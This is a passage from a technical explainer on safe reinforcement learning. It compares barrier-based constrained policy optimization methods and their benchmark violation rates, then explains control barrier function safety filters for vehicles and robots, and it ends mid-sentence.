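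Dividing by 1 + p keeps a large weight from causing a very large update. At p = 10, the reward advantage is weighted by 1/11 and the cost advantage by 10/11, so the update mostly lowers cost. The maximum weight therefore also matters for recovery, because a low maximum leaves more of the update devoted to reward.

The weight also depends on the cost of the policy that collected the data. It stays fixed during an update, whereas a true barrier would steepen as the policy approached the limit. An update can therefore cross the limit before the weight changes. Unlike LB-SGD, the code does not check the new policy's slack, and it relies on PPO's clipping to keep each change small.

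### C-TRPO: a barrier in the distance

C-TRPO leaves the objective alone and changes what counts as a long step. Its barrier term is

B = φ(s − K) − φ(s) + φ′(s)·K,

where φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as the slack goes to zero. B is the gap between φ at the predicted new slack, s − K, and the tangent to φ at the current slack. This construction is called a Bregman divergence, and the KL divergence is another example of it. With φ(s) = −log s,

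B = −log(1 − K/s) − K/s.

B is then 0.005 if the update would use up a tenth of the slack, 0.19 for half and 1.4 for nine tenths, and it goes to infinity as K approaches s. Since D + β·B must stay below δ, a policy near the limit can raise its cost only slightly in each update.

C-TRPO runs the current policy and estimates its slack. If the policy is feasible, the algorithm takes a TRPO step with D + β·B in place of D, and shortens the step if the estimated distance is too large. Otherwise, it takes a recovery step. In the TRPO step, the barrier adds curvature only in the directions that change the cost, so the trust region is narrower in those directions, but the policy can still take long steps parallel to the boundary. The step only has to stay within one quadratic region, whereas a CPO step must also satisfy a linear cost limit.

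This design removes IPO's offset. IPO's barrier has a nonzero slope at the current policy, so it cancels the reward gradient at a slack of 1/(t·λ), and training stops there. B has zero value and zero slope at K = 0, so it never cancels the reward gradient at the current policy. If a small feasible change would raise the reward, C-TRPO can always make it by taking a short enough step. C-TRPO measures B from the new policy after each update, so the point where B is flat moves with the policy.

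The table compares the longest steps toward the limit in an exact update for the machine problem, with β = 1 and, as before, δ = 0.005. The last column uses φ(s) = s·log s, which Milosevic and colleagues chose for their experiments because it performed better.

| Current slack | CPO | C-TRPO, −log s | C-TRPO, s·log s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0096 | 0.029 |
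| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00097 | 0.0081 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000097 | 0.001 |

With −log s, each step uses at most about a tenth of the remaining slack, so the slack shrinks geometrically and never reaches zero. With s·log s, steps use a larger share of the slack as it shrinks, and the step in the last row uses all of it.

The reason is that with s·log s the barrier term becomes

B = K − (s − K)·log(s/(s − K)).

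As K approaches s, the second part vanishes and B approaches s, which is finite. A policy exactly at the cost limit is therefore inside the trust region whenever D + β·s is at most δ. Milosevic and colleagues define B as infinite beyond the limit, so an exact update still cannot produce a policy predicted to exceed it, but it can produce one with no slack. Starting from a slack of 0.1, the machine reaches its limit on the sixth update with s·log s, whereas with −log s it still has a slack of 0.054. In their proof that C-TRPO becomes CPO as β goes to zero, Milosevic and colleagues state that B goes to infinity at the cost limit, which is true for −log s but not for s·log s.

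This difference probably matters little in practice. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the slack is measured in the same units, δ = 0.01 and β = 1. The limit then falls inside the trust region only when the slack is below 0.01, and sampling noise in the estimated cost is likely to be far larger than that. The difference matters more when the barrier is relied on to keep every predicted slack positive, in which case −log s is the better choice.

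The setting β controls how cautious the updates are. As β grows, C-TRPO stops accepting any predicted rise in cost. Milosevic and colleagues recommend β = 1 because higher values lowered the return on the task where they varied β. Part of the reason is that estimates of B are noisier than estimates of D.

### What the C-TRPO theorems cover

If training starts from a feasible policy and uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the safety theorem guarantees that every later policy is also feasible. The proof requires φ to become infinitely steep at zero slack, which holds for both −log s and s·log s. It also assumes that the policy's parameters can represent every possible policy. Milosevic and colleagues restrict their analysis to finite numbers of states and actions.

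The machine problem shows why the theorem holds. If we keep only the barrier part of the distance, with β = 1, the speed rises at a rate of r divided by the curvature of φ. For −log s, this curvature is 1/s², so the slack falls at a rate of r·s². Starting from s₀, the slack after a training time τ is

1/(1/s₀ + r·τ).

The slack is always positive, and for long times it is close to 1/(r·τ). A logarithmic barrier in the objective leaves a slack of μ/r, so training for a long time τ has nearly the same effect as lowering μ to 1/τ. A follow-up paper, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), argues that C-TRPO in general follows the central path of a barrier method.

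For s·log s, the slack falls at a rate of r·s, so it decays exponentially but stays positive. The six updates above are consistent with this because the theorem does not cover steps of a fixed size. The continuous-time path slows down as it nears the boundary, while a trust-region update always moves to the edge of the trust region.

A second theorem states that, under the same assumptions, the policy converges to an optimal feasible one. If several policies are optimal, training leads to the one closest to the starting policy, measured by the exact distance that C-TRPO approximates. This policy meets a constraint with equality only if every optimal policy does. Suppose every optimal delivery route uses up the robot's energy budget, but only some also use up its noise budget. Training then ends with a policy that leaves some of the noise budget unused. The central path of a linear program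 has a similar property.

For actual updates, Milosevic and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as CPO's, but with δ − β·B in place of δ. When the barrier term uses part of the allowed distance, the policy can change less, so the bound on the prediction error is smaller. But an update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged has B = 0, so its error term is the same as CPO's. The policy can still break the limit by visiting states that the data did not cover well.

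According to its abstract, C-TRPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. This holds for the continuous-time version and for exact updates that use the true cost of the new policy. The practical algorithm estimates both the slack and the change in cost, and it includes a recovery step because these estimates can be wrong.

### Recovery steps and hysteresis

CPO starts recovery only when a single step cannot bring the policy back to the limit. In the machine problem, a speed of 1.05 is within one step of the limit, so the ordinary update returns the machine to 1. From a speed of 1.3, CPO first has to take recovery steps of 0.1. C-TRPO starts recovery whenever the policy is above the limit, because the barrier is undefined there and the ordinary update cannot be used. During recovery, it minimizes cost alone, with the plain KL divergence as the distance.

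A policy that returns barely inside the limit still has little slack. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 24.9, the slack is 0.1, so the barrier permits only very small increases in cost, and a small estimation error can put the policy back outside. Milosevic and colleagues found that runs that started outside the limit could get stuck at the boundary this way.

They solved this with hysteresis, using one threshold to start recovery and a stricter one to end it. Recovery starts when the cost exceeds the limit and ends when the cost has fallen to 0.8 of the limit. With a limit of 25, the policy resumes ordinary training at a cost of 20, which leaves a slack of 5. Estimates of B also tend to be more reliable at that slack. The cost may then rise to 25 again before the next recovery, so the slack is not permanent.

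Milosevic and colleagues also added hysteresis to CPO. This reduced violations, but CPO with hysteresis still accumulated more of them than C-TRPO without it. C-TRPO's return was slightly lower. Recovery steps ignore the reward, so when a policy often crosses the limit, much of its training undoes earlier gains in reward.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the reward in the objective during recovery and adjusts the correction to the steepness of the cost. If the cost is 2 above the limit and changes by 4 per unit of distance in parameter space, the shortest way back is 0.5 units. If it changes by 1 per unit, the shortest way back is 2 units. CSPO adds a term to the multiplier that grows with the violation and shrinks with the square of the steepness. The term is meant to cover a set fraction of the distance back to the limit, which avoids overshooting where the cost is steep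 and slow recovery where it is flat. It is zero at every feasible policy, so it does not change the solution, but it does nothing to prevent the first violation.

### Relaxed barriers for policies

Several later methods keep the penalty finite everywhere, so training can start or continue outside the feasible set. Like the relaxed barriers described earlier, they enforce the constraint only if the multiplier stays below a certain value.

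Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, use the softplus function as a penalty,

(1/k)·log(1 + e^(k·v)),

where v is the predicted violation (negative inside the limit) and k sets how sharply the penalty turns on. The slope rises smoothly from nearly 0 well inside the limit to 1/2 at the limit, and approaches 1 far outside.

In the machine problem with k = 10, the speed settles 0.14 below the limit at r = 0.2, exactly on it at r = 0.5 and 0.22 above it at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or more, the speed increases forever. Dey and colleagues describe a coefficient that starts low and rises with each violation. It could prevent this increase, but their stated objective doesn't include it. When Milosevic and colleagues tested P2BPO for their follow-up, its final cost was "off the charts", and they suggested the missing coefficient as a possible reason. In Dey and colleagues' tests, P2BPO stayed within the limit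 on seven of eight tasks.

Dey and colleagues also prove that their optimal objective value exceeds the constrained one by at most m·log(2)/k, where both are minimized. Like IPO's proof, theirs infers a minimum from zero slope. For a global minimum, the inequality follows without this inference, because the penalty at any feasible policy is at most log(2)/k per constraint. The inequality limits how much worse the penalized optimum can be, but not how far that optimum can exceed the cost limit. In the machine problem with r = 2, it holds even as the speed goes to infinity.

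Smoothed log-barrier actor-critic methods keep the logarithm until the slack is small, then continue it as a straight line. The slack is computed from the critic, a network that estimates the long-run cost of the policy, which is the actor. If the barrier weight is 0.01 and the line starts at a slack of 0.001, the slope never exceeds 10. The limit therefore holds only while the multiplier is below 10 and the critic's estimates are accurate. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds barrier terms to the objective only as the policy nears the limit, to avoid the oscillations of Lagrangian methods that react after a violation.

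The follow-up to C-TRPO relaxes the receding barrier instead of a fixed one. Its algorithm, C3PO, adds a penalty to the PPO objective if an update's predicted rise in cost exceeds a fraction w of the current slack. The experiments used w = 0.05, which corresponds to limiting B, with φ = −log s, to about 0.0013. If every update stayed within this allowance and the predictions were exact, at least 0.6% of the original slack would remain after 100 updates.

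When the policy is already over the limit, C3PO penalizes it until the predicted cost returns to the limit, so no separate recovery step is needed. The penalty is linear and finite, and it enforces the limit only if its coefficient exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues present C3PO mainly for cases where only the final policy has to be safe, such as training in simulation. Training on real equipment would also require protection against violations during training, which a finite penalty cannot guarantee.

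## How often policies trained this way exceed their cost limit

The guarantees for CPO, IPO and C-TRPO assume exact estimates or very small steps, so only experiments can show how well these algorithms keep to a cost limit. In published benchmarks, all three ended above the limit on some tasks. The excess was usually below 20%, but on one task it was a third or more.

### Safety Gym and an early verdict on CPO

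Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the Safety Gym benchmark in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because earlier papers had used different tasks and measures of safety. In its 18 simulated tasks, a robot receives a reward for doing its job and a separate cost for unsafe behavior. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a policy can't memorize a safe route. OpenAI's 2019 release announcement, *Safety Gym*, compares the goal to a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

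Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the final policy's reward and cost, and the average cost over all of training. They compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, which adjust a multiplier during training, and were surprised that CPO did poorly. Achiam, one of Ray's coauthors, had been the lead author of the CPO paper two years earlier, so a bias against CPO is unlikely.

### C-TRPO against nine other methods

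Milosevic and colleagues trained C-TRPO and nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark suite, with five random seeds and 10 million steps per run. The four locomotion tasks reward distance and penalize high speed, and the four navigation tasks reward reaching goals and penalize unsafe states.

Besides final cost, they measured cost regret, which adds up the excess over the limit across all updates. If the limit is 25 and successive costs are 15, 27, 24 and 30, the average cost is 24, but the cost regret is 0 + 2 + 0 + 5 = 7. Costs below the limit can offset violations in the average but not in cost regret.

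When they combined the results from all tasks, Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's final policies were within the cost limit and CPO's exceeded it. The results for individual tasks are less clear. P3O, the third method in the table, adds a fixed linear penalty to PPO.

| Task | Final cost: C-TRPO | CPO | P3O | Cost regret: C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 18.8 | 25.1 | 21.2 | 244 | 1,324 | 11 |
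| HalfCheetah | 20.0 | 23.1 | 27.0 | 105 | 1,142 | 228 |
| Humanoid | 12.2 | 16.2 | 4.2 | 186 | 117 | 0 |
| Hopper | 20.4 | 25.7 | 14.6 | 1,056 | 3,568 | 14 |
| CarButton | 36.8 | 33.5 | 40.9 | 6,300 | 6,067 | 12,134 |
| PointGoal | 29.6 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 2,460 | 2,532 | 1,215 |
| RacecarCircle | 21.7 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 1,466 | 2,247 | 1,368 |
| PointPush | 27.1 | 28.9 | 14.1 | 2,626 | 2,701 | 832 |

Measured against a cost limit of 25, the value used in the CSPO study described below, C-TRPO exceeded the limit on three of the eight tasks and CPO on five, though CPO was over by less than 1 on two of them. The confidence intervals are wide because each task had only five runs. C-TRPO's intervals lie entirely above 25 on CarButton and PointGoal, while none of CPO's do. C-TRPO's final policies still look safer overall, with an unweighted average cost of 23.3 compared with 25.5 for CPO, because low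 costs on tasks such as Humanoid offset the high cost on CarButton.

The evidence that C-TRPO reduces violations during training is stronger, but it comes mainly from locomotion tasks. C-TRPO's cost regret was less than a tenth of CPO's on HalfCheetah and less than a fifth on Ant, but the two methods had almost equal regret on three of the four navigation tasks. If each update uses 20,000 steps, as in the CSPO study, a run has 500 updates, and C-TRPO's regret on CarButton corresponds to exceeding the cost limit by an average of 12.6 per update. The final policies exceeded it by 11.8, so C-TRPO was probably over the limit for most of training on this task.

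P3O had less regret than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks. On the locomotion tasks, it earned about as much reward as C-TRPO. On the navigation tasks, it usually stayed far below the cost limit but earned much less reward than C-TRPO, with 5.7 versus 20.9 on PointGoal and 0.9 versus 30.3 on RacecarCircle.

The study also qualifies the 2019 conclusion about CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to TRPO, finished training with a cost above 25 on only one task, so its final policies were safer than CPO's. But it had more cost regret than CPO on all eight tasks, because its cost oscillated around the limit during training. A Lagrangian method may be the better choice for training in simulation, where only the final policy has to be safe.

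### The CSPO comparison

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, their own method, with 11 others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. They set the cost limit at 25 and ran each method with five seeds for 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs. The costs below are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) over the last 100 epochs.

| Task | IPO | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
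| Ant | 26.6 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 27.1 | 28.1 | 23.2 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 34.7 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 28.6 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 27.5 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 23.7 |

On the other two tasks, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, IPO's costs were 23.8 and 25.6, and C-TRPO's were 15.3 and 16.5. Across all nine tasks, IPO exceeded the limit on eight, CPO on at least four, C-TRPO on three and CSPO on none.

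These violations differ in seriousness. IPO's cost of 25.6 on Swimmer is 2% over the limit and within the margin of error, while its cost of 34.7 on CarButton is 39% over. The CarButton limit was achievable, since CSPO met it with a cost of 23.4 and a reward of 0.70. C-TRPO had a cost of 34.8 there and a lower reward of 0.65.

Belouadah and colleagues also defined two measures of behavior during training. Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. They report time to safety for CSPO and five other methods, none of which is a barrier method. CSPO took 2.3 to 8.2 epochs on average, depending on the task, and was fastest on six of nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to PPO, took 5.1 to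 26.3 epochs. An epoch contains 20,000 steps, so a policy that recovers in four epochs is over its limit for 80,000 steps.

CSPO also violated the limit often, although its average cost stayed below it. On five of the nine tasks, Belouadah and colleagues counted more than 100 violations per run. Each violation must be a single epoch, because 100 violations lasting four or five epochs each would fill almost the entire run. So CSPO was over the limit in at least a fifth of epochs on those tasks.

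### Why policies end up over the limit

Some of these violations may be measurement error. If an epoch contains 20 episodes and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the epoch's average cost has a standard error of about 4.5. A policy with a true expected cost of 24 would then appear to exceed a limit of 25 in about 41% of epochs. This error can make both the measured violation frequency and the measured cost regret too high.

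Noise also causes real violations, because the algorithm acts on the same estimates. With a cost limit of 25, if it measures a cost of 20 when the true cost is 24, it calculates a slack of 5 instead of 1 and allows the cost to increase too much. Milosevic and colleagues tested this on the Ant task by adding noise to C-TRPO's estimates of long-run cost. Cost regret rose with the noise, while the final reward fell only slightly, so someone watching only the reward could miss the problem.

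A second cause is error in predicting a new policy's cost from data collected with the old policy. This error can put the true cost over the limit even if every estimate for the old policy was accurate. CPO is especially prone to this because it can take full-sized steps until it reaches the limit.

Training may also start with a policy that already exceeds the limit, and a barrier cannot prevent the violations that occur before the cost falls to the limit. If an untrained policy has a cost of 60 and each update lowers it by 1, the policy stays above a limit of 25 for 35 updates and accumulates a cost regret of 630.

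Fallbacks in the code probably explain much of IPO's record on cost limits. Belouadah and colleagues ran IPO in the OmniSafe library, which replaces the barrier with a linear penalty once the cost is over the limit, so their results reflect the penalty as much as the barrier.

Results also depend on each method's settings, and researchers usually tune their own method most carefully. Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's main parameter to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, while the settings they list for the other methods are the same for every task. Milosevic and colleagues kept C-TRPO's settings fixed across tasks, but they had chosen its barrier function partly because it performed well in their experiments. The same algorithm can also perform very differently in different studies. On Hopper, IPO earned a reward of 1,535 in the C-TRPO study and 186 in the CSPO study. Small differences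 between methods are therefore weak evidence, but both studies found that IPO, CPO and C-TRPO went well over the cost limit on CarButton.

### A safe average can hide unsafe episodes

All the costs above are averages over episodes. Suppose the limit is 25. Each of the following policies has a mean cost of 24.

| Policy | Costs of its episodes | Share of episodes above 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | always 24 | 0% |
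| B | 15 in 90% of episodes, 105 in 10% | 10% |
| C | 0 in 99% of episodes, 2,400 in 1% | 1% |
| D | 0 in 5% of episodes, about 25.3 in 95% | 95% |

Under a CMDP, all four policies count as equally safe. If costs can't be negative, a mean of 24 guarantees only that at most 96% of episodes reach a cost of 25. Policy D exceeds the limit most often, but policy C could be the most dangerous, depending on what a cost of 2,400 represents.

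Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. A robot that touches an obstacle for one step on 24 separate occasions scores 1, while one that stays in contact for 24 consecutive steps scores 24, although both have the same total cost.

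Another option is to limit the highest cost at any single step. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that limiting the expected value of this maximum still permits frequent violations if its distribution has a long tail. They limit the expected value plus a multiple of the variance, so a policy whose maximum cost varies more must have a lower average maximum.

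### Limiting the probability of a bad episode

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* applies a similar idea to an episode's total cost. Its algorithm, Canary, is designed to keep the probability of exceeding the limit below a chosen value, such as 2%. Estimating that probability by counting violations is difficult because, at a true rate of 2%, a batch of 20 episodes contains no violations about two thirds of the time and so gives the algorithm no signal.

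Canary instead uses the mean and variance of the cost, which it can estimate from every episode. For a mean m below the limit L and a standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality states that

probability of reaching L ≤ σ²/(σ² + (L − m)²).

The bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To lower it to 2%, the mean has to be at least 7σ below the limit. With a limit of 25 and σ = 3, the mean can be at most 4. A policy with a mean of 24 meets the condition only if σ is below about 0.14. This is a form of constraint tightening in which the margin grows with the standard deviation of the cost.

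The experiments used three environments, with 30 seeds each and a target violation rate of at most 2%. In EcoAnt, a walking robot has a limited battery. PointGoal is a navigation task, and IcyLake is a grid of 16 cells with icy tiles to avoid. The version of CPO used here limits the probability of a violation instead of the mean cost. CVaR-CPO limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The table covers the second half of training, and "seeds within target" is the share of runs with an average violation rate of at most 2%.

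| Environment | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds within target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

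CPO's rate was 1.5 to 3 times the target, even though it limited that rate directly. Canary met the target most reliably overall, but its reward was considerably lower. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was equally reliable and got more reward.

Canary succeeded partly because its bound is loose. The Cantelli condition requires the mean cost to be at least 7σ below the limit, but every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended in violation of it, with typical means only 6.1σ below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0σ on PointGoal. The actual violation rates were still mostly below 2%, because Cantelli's inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred.

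A less cautious formula could have badly underestimated the violation rate. If costs were normally distributed, margins of 6.1σ on EcoAnt and 5.0σ on PointGoal would make violations almost impossible. The actual rates were higher than a normal distribution implies, by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and 30,000 on PointGoal.

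## Control barrier functions: correcting each action before it is taken

A control barrier function (CBF) constrains the state of a moving system at every moment, whereas a cost limit constrains only a policy's average cost over many episodes. Engineers usually build the CBF into a safety filter, which checks each action a controller proposes and, if necessary, changes it before the machine carries it out. The controller can be a trained policy, a conventional program or a person.

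A filter has to keep the system in states from which it can continue safely, so checking that the next state is allowed isn't enough. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give the example of a car whose steering doesn't match a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may have reached a state from which no steering can keep it there.

### The safe set and the condition on h

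The state x contains everything needed to predict the motion, such as position and speed, and u is the action. Most of the theory assumes that x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, where f is the motion without any action and g is the effect of the action. The safe set is the set of states where a chosen function h(x) is zero or positive. It is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

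In 1942 Nagumo proved that a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on its boundary, provided that the gradient of h is nonzero there. Without the gradient requirement, a vehicle could meet this condition while driving through a wall. For example, if h is the cube of the distance to the wall, its rate of change at the wall is zero at any speed.

A simple filter based on Nagumo's theorem leaves every action alone until the system reaches the boundary, then switches to a safe controller. When Wabersich and colleagues tried this on a simulated inverted pendulum, the motor torque chattered near the boundary. Some earlier barrier methods instead never let h fall, even far from the boundary. Under such a rule, a car could never get closer to the one ahead.

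The modern condition lies between the two:

rate of change of h ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. Any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace a·h. The function h is a CBF if at least one available action meets the condition in every state of the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* gives the main theorem: a controller that always chooses such actions, and whose actions don't change too abruptly with the state, makes the safe set forward invariant. Conversely, if some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, its h meets the condition for some choice of the increasing function. The condition is therefore no stricter than it has to be.

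### The smallest correction

To choose among the allowed actions, the standard filter solves a small optimization problem at every update:

minimize |u − u₀|² subject to (rate of change of h under u) ≥ −a·h,

where u₀ is the proposed action. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program (QP), which computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, report that controllers of this form ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

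With one constraint and no limits on the action, the QP has a closed-form solution. Let b be the vector of how much each component of the action raises the rate of change of h, and let q be the amount by which the proposed action falls short of the condition. If q is zero or negative, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter outputs

u = u₀ + q·b/|b|².

Suppose a drone with directly controlled velocity is 0.5 meters from a wall, a is 1 per second, and the pilot asks for 2 m/s toward the wall and 1 m/s along it. The drone may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the shortfall is 1.5 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

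The CBF filter makes the smallest possible correction at each moment, but not over the whole run. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, note that researchers often call the resulting actions myopic. In the pendulum test, the desired torque switched between its extremes for six seconds. An idealized filter, given every future command in advance, overrode the torque for less than two seconds at the start, then left it unchanged. The CBF filter, which had no information about future commands, kept intervening.

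### A vehicle heading for a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall, and the controller sets its speed v directly. Let h be the distance left. Then h falls at a rate of v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ a·h.

The filter outputs the proposed speed or a·h, whichever is lower. Once the cap applies, the distance shrinks as exp(−a·t), which is always positive, so the vehicle never hits the wall. The table shows the result if the driver keeps requesting 2 m/s.

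| a (per second) | Distance at which the filter starts to act | Hardest braking | Distance left 5 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 m | 0.4 m/s² | 3.7 m |
| 1 | 2 m | 2 m/s² | 1.3 cm |
| 5 | 0.4 m | 10 m/s² | practically zero |

A CBF thus permits boundary-hugging by design. The condition limits how fast the vehicle approaches the wall, but the vehicle keeps approaching as long as the driver pushes it forward. Reducing a only delays this. With a = 0.2, the vehicle still reaches a distance of 1.3 cm from the wall about 33 seconds after the filter starts to act.

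The strength of the push toward the boundary matters less with a control barrier function than with a logarithmic barrier, where the margin is inversely proportional to that strength. With a control barrier function, the same speed cap applies near the wall whether the driver asks for 2 m/s or 20 m/s.

To keep the vehicle from ending up at the wall, the designer has to shift h. If h is the distance left minus 0.5 meters, the vehicle slows toward a point half a meter from the wall. This is constraint tightening again. It lets the designer choose where the vehicle ends up, using the shift, separately from how abruptly it gets there, which depends on a.

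### Barriers that are infinite at the boundary

The first CBFs were more like the barriers used in optimization, because they used a function, such as B = 1/h, that goes to infinity at the boundary. Ames and colleagues call them reciprocal barriers. The condition on these barriers limits the growth rate of B to γ/B, where γ is a positive number. For B = 1/h, this means that h may fall no faster than γ·h³. A vehicle that starts 1 meter from the wall with γ = 1 is still at least 30 cm away after 5 seconds and 10 cm away after 50 seconds. The vehicle approaches slowly because h is cubed in this limit, and a standard barrier can use the same limit.

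Reciprocal barriers have two practical drawbacks. Their values grow without limit near the boundary, which is awkward for embedded computers, and they are undefined outside the safe set. The standard kind, also called a zeroing barrier, is zero on the boundary and negative outside. When h is negative, −a·h is positive, so the condition requires h to rise. If a = 1, a vehicle 0.2 meters over the line must back up at 0.2 m/s or more, and its distance over the line shrinks exponentially.

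This return helps only if crossing the line does no harm. If the hazard is a real wall, the designer should place the line some distance in front of it.

### Actions held between updates

The exponential approach assumes that the filter updates the speed continuously. A digital controller instead measures the state, chooses an action and holds it for a time step T. If the vehicle holds a speed of a·h for the whole step, the distance changes from h to

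(1 − a·T)·h.

With a = 10 and T = 0.2 seconds, the factor is −1, so the vehicle ends the step as far past the wall as it was in front of it. A driver who asks for 2 m/s can overshoot by up to 0.2 meters, even though every action met the condition when the filter chose it. If the wall were a painted line, the vehicle would then back up by up to 0.4 meters and repeat the cycle. When this failure occurs, h changes sign from one sample to the next and the commands alternate in direction.

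For this vehicle the repair is to keep a·T at or below 1. At T = 0.2, a can be at most 5. Most systems need more, because the rate of change of h can itself change during a step, as when a robot turns while passing an obstacle. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, replace the condition with

rate of change of h ≥ −(γ/T)·h + T·η/2,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and η is a bound on how quickly the rate can fall. During a step, this fall can lower h by at most η·T²/2 below a straight-line prediction, and the extra term covers that loss. For the vehicle, η is zero and the condition reduces to a·T ≤ 1.

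The extra term keeps the system up to T²·η/(2γ) from the boundary, so halving the time step cuts this margin to a quarter. Other methods require the original condition to hold throughout the step, and their margins shrink no faster than in proportion to T. Breeden and colleagues calculated the smallest achievable margins for a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle of radius 10.

| Time step | Earlier method | Earlier method with a tighter bound | New condition |
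|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

At a time step of 0.1, the earlier method therefore excludes far more space than the task contains. In simulation, the robot passed through a corridor 0.3 units wide under the new condition but stopped under the best alternative. The time step T must still be short enough under the new condition, because the term T·η/2 grows with T and can eventually rule out every available action.

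Another approach, used in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with State and Input Dependent Safety Constraints* (2024), is to predict h at the end of the step and add a margin for how far it could fall during the step. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts small violations and proves that they stay below any chosen size if the error from holding the action is small enough.

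### Disturbances

The vehicle can also overshoot if it does not move exactly as commanded. If it moves up to w faster than commanded, then under the cap v ≤ a·h it can drift past the wall until h = −w/a, where the commanded reverse speed cancels the error. With w = 0.1 m/s, this is 10 cm past the wall at a = 1 and 1 cm at a = 10. A larger a reduces the overshoot from such disturbances but requires harder braking and more frequent updates.

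Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, turned this into a general theory. A set is input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set is forward invariant, with the enlargement depending on the size of the disturbance. With the condition −a·h, the enlargement is inversely proportional to a. They cite earlier experiments in which small sensing errors took cars out of narrow lanes and delays made flying robots collide. Engineers had usually added a buffer in such cases but could not calculate how large it should be.

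Not every safe controller has this property. In one of their examples, x changes at a rate of −x + x²·u and must stay at or below 2. With u = 0, x shrinks toward zero, so this controller is safe. But if a disturbance adds a constant 1 to u, x rises at a rate of 2 at the boundary and continues to grow without limit.

Their repair adds b, the effect of the action on the rate of change of h, to the controller's output. A disturbance in the action does the most harm where b is large in magnitude, which is also where the added term is largest. In the example, b is −x², and the theory guarantees that disturbances of size up to 1 cannot take x beyond 2.25. This guarantee is cautious, because under a constant disturbance of 1, x now falls from the boundary at a rate of 14 and never crosses it.

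The extra push also acts when there is no disturbance, which can make the system more conservative than necessary. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reduces this conservatism by letting the allowance for disturbances vary with the state. The paper applies the method to cruise control for a heavy truck.

If the designer knows w, a simpler fix is to lower the vehicle's cap to a·h − w. The vehicle then never passes the wall. If the error doesn't occur, the vehicle stops a distance w/a short of the wall, which is 10 cm when a = 1.

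### Constraints that respond late

Real vehicles don't change speed instantly. The controller sets the acceleration, which changes the speed, which changes the distance. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears, which is 2 for distance and acceleration. The condition v ≤ a·h then doesn't contain the action, so in any state it allows either every acceleration or none. A filter built this way does nothing until the vehicle is already going too fast, at which point the QP has no solution.

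High-order CBFs, which include the exponential CBFs in *Control Barrier Functions*, apply the condition twice. The speed cap defines a second function, p = a₁·h − v, which is positive while the vehicle is below the cap. Requiring p to fall no faster than a₂·p gives

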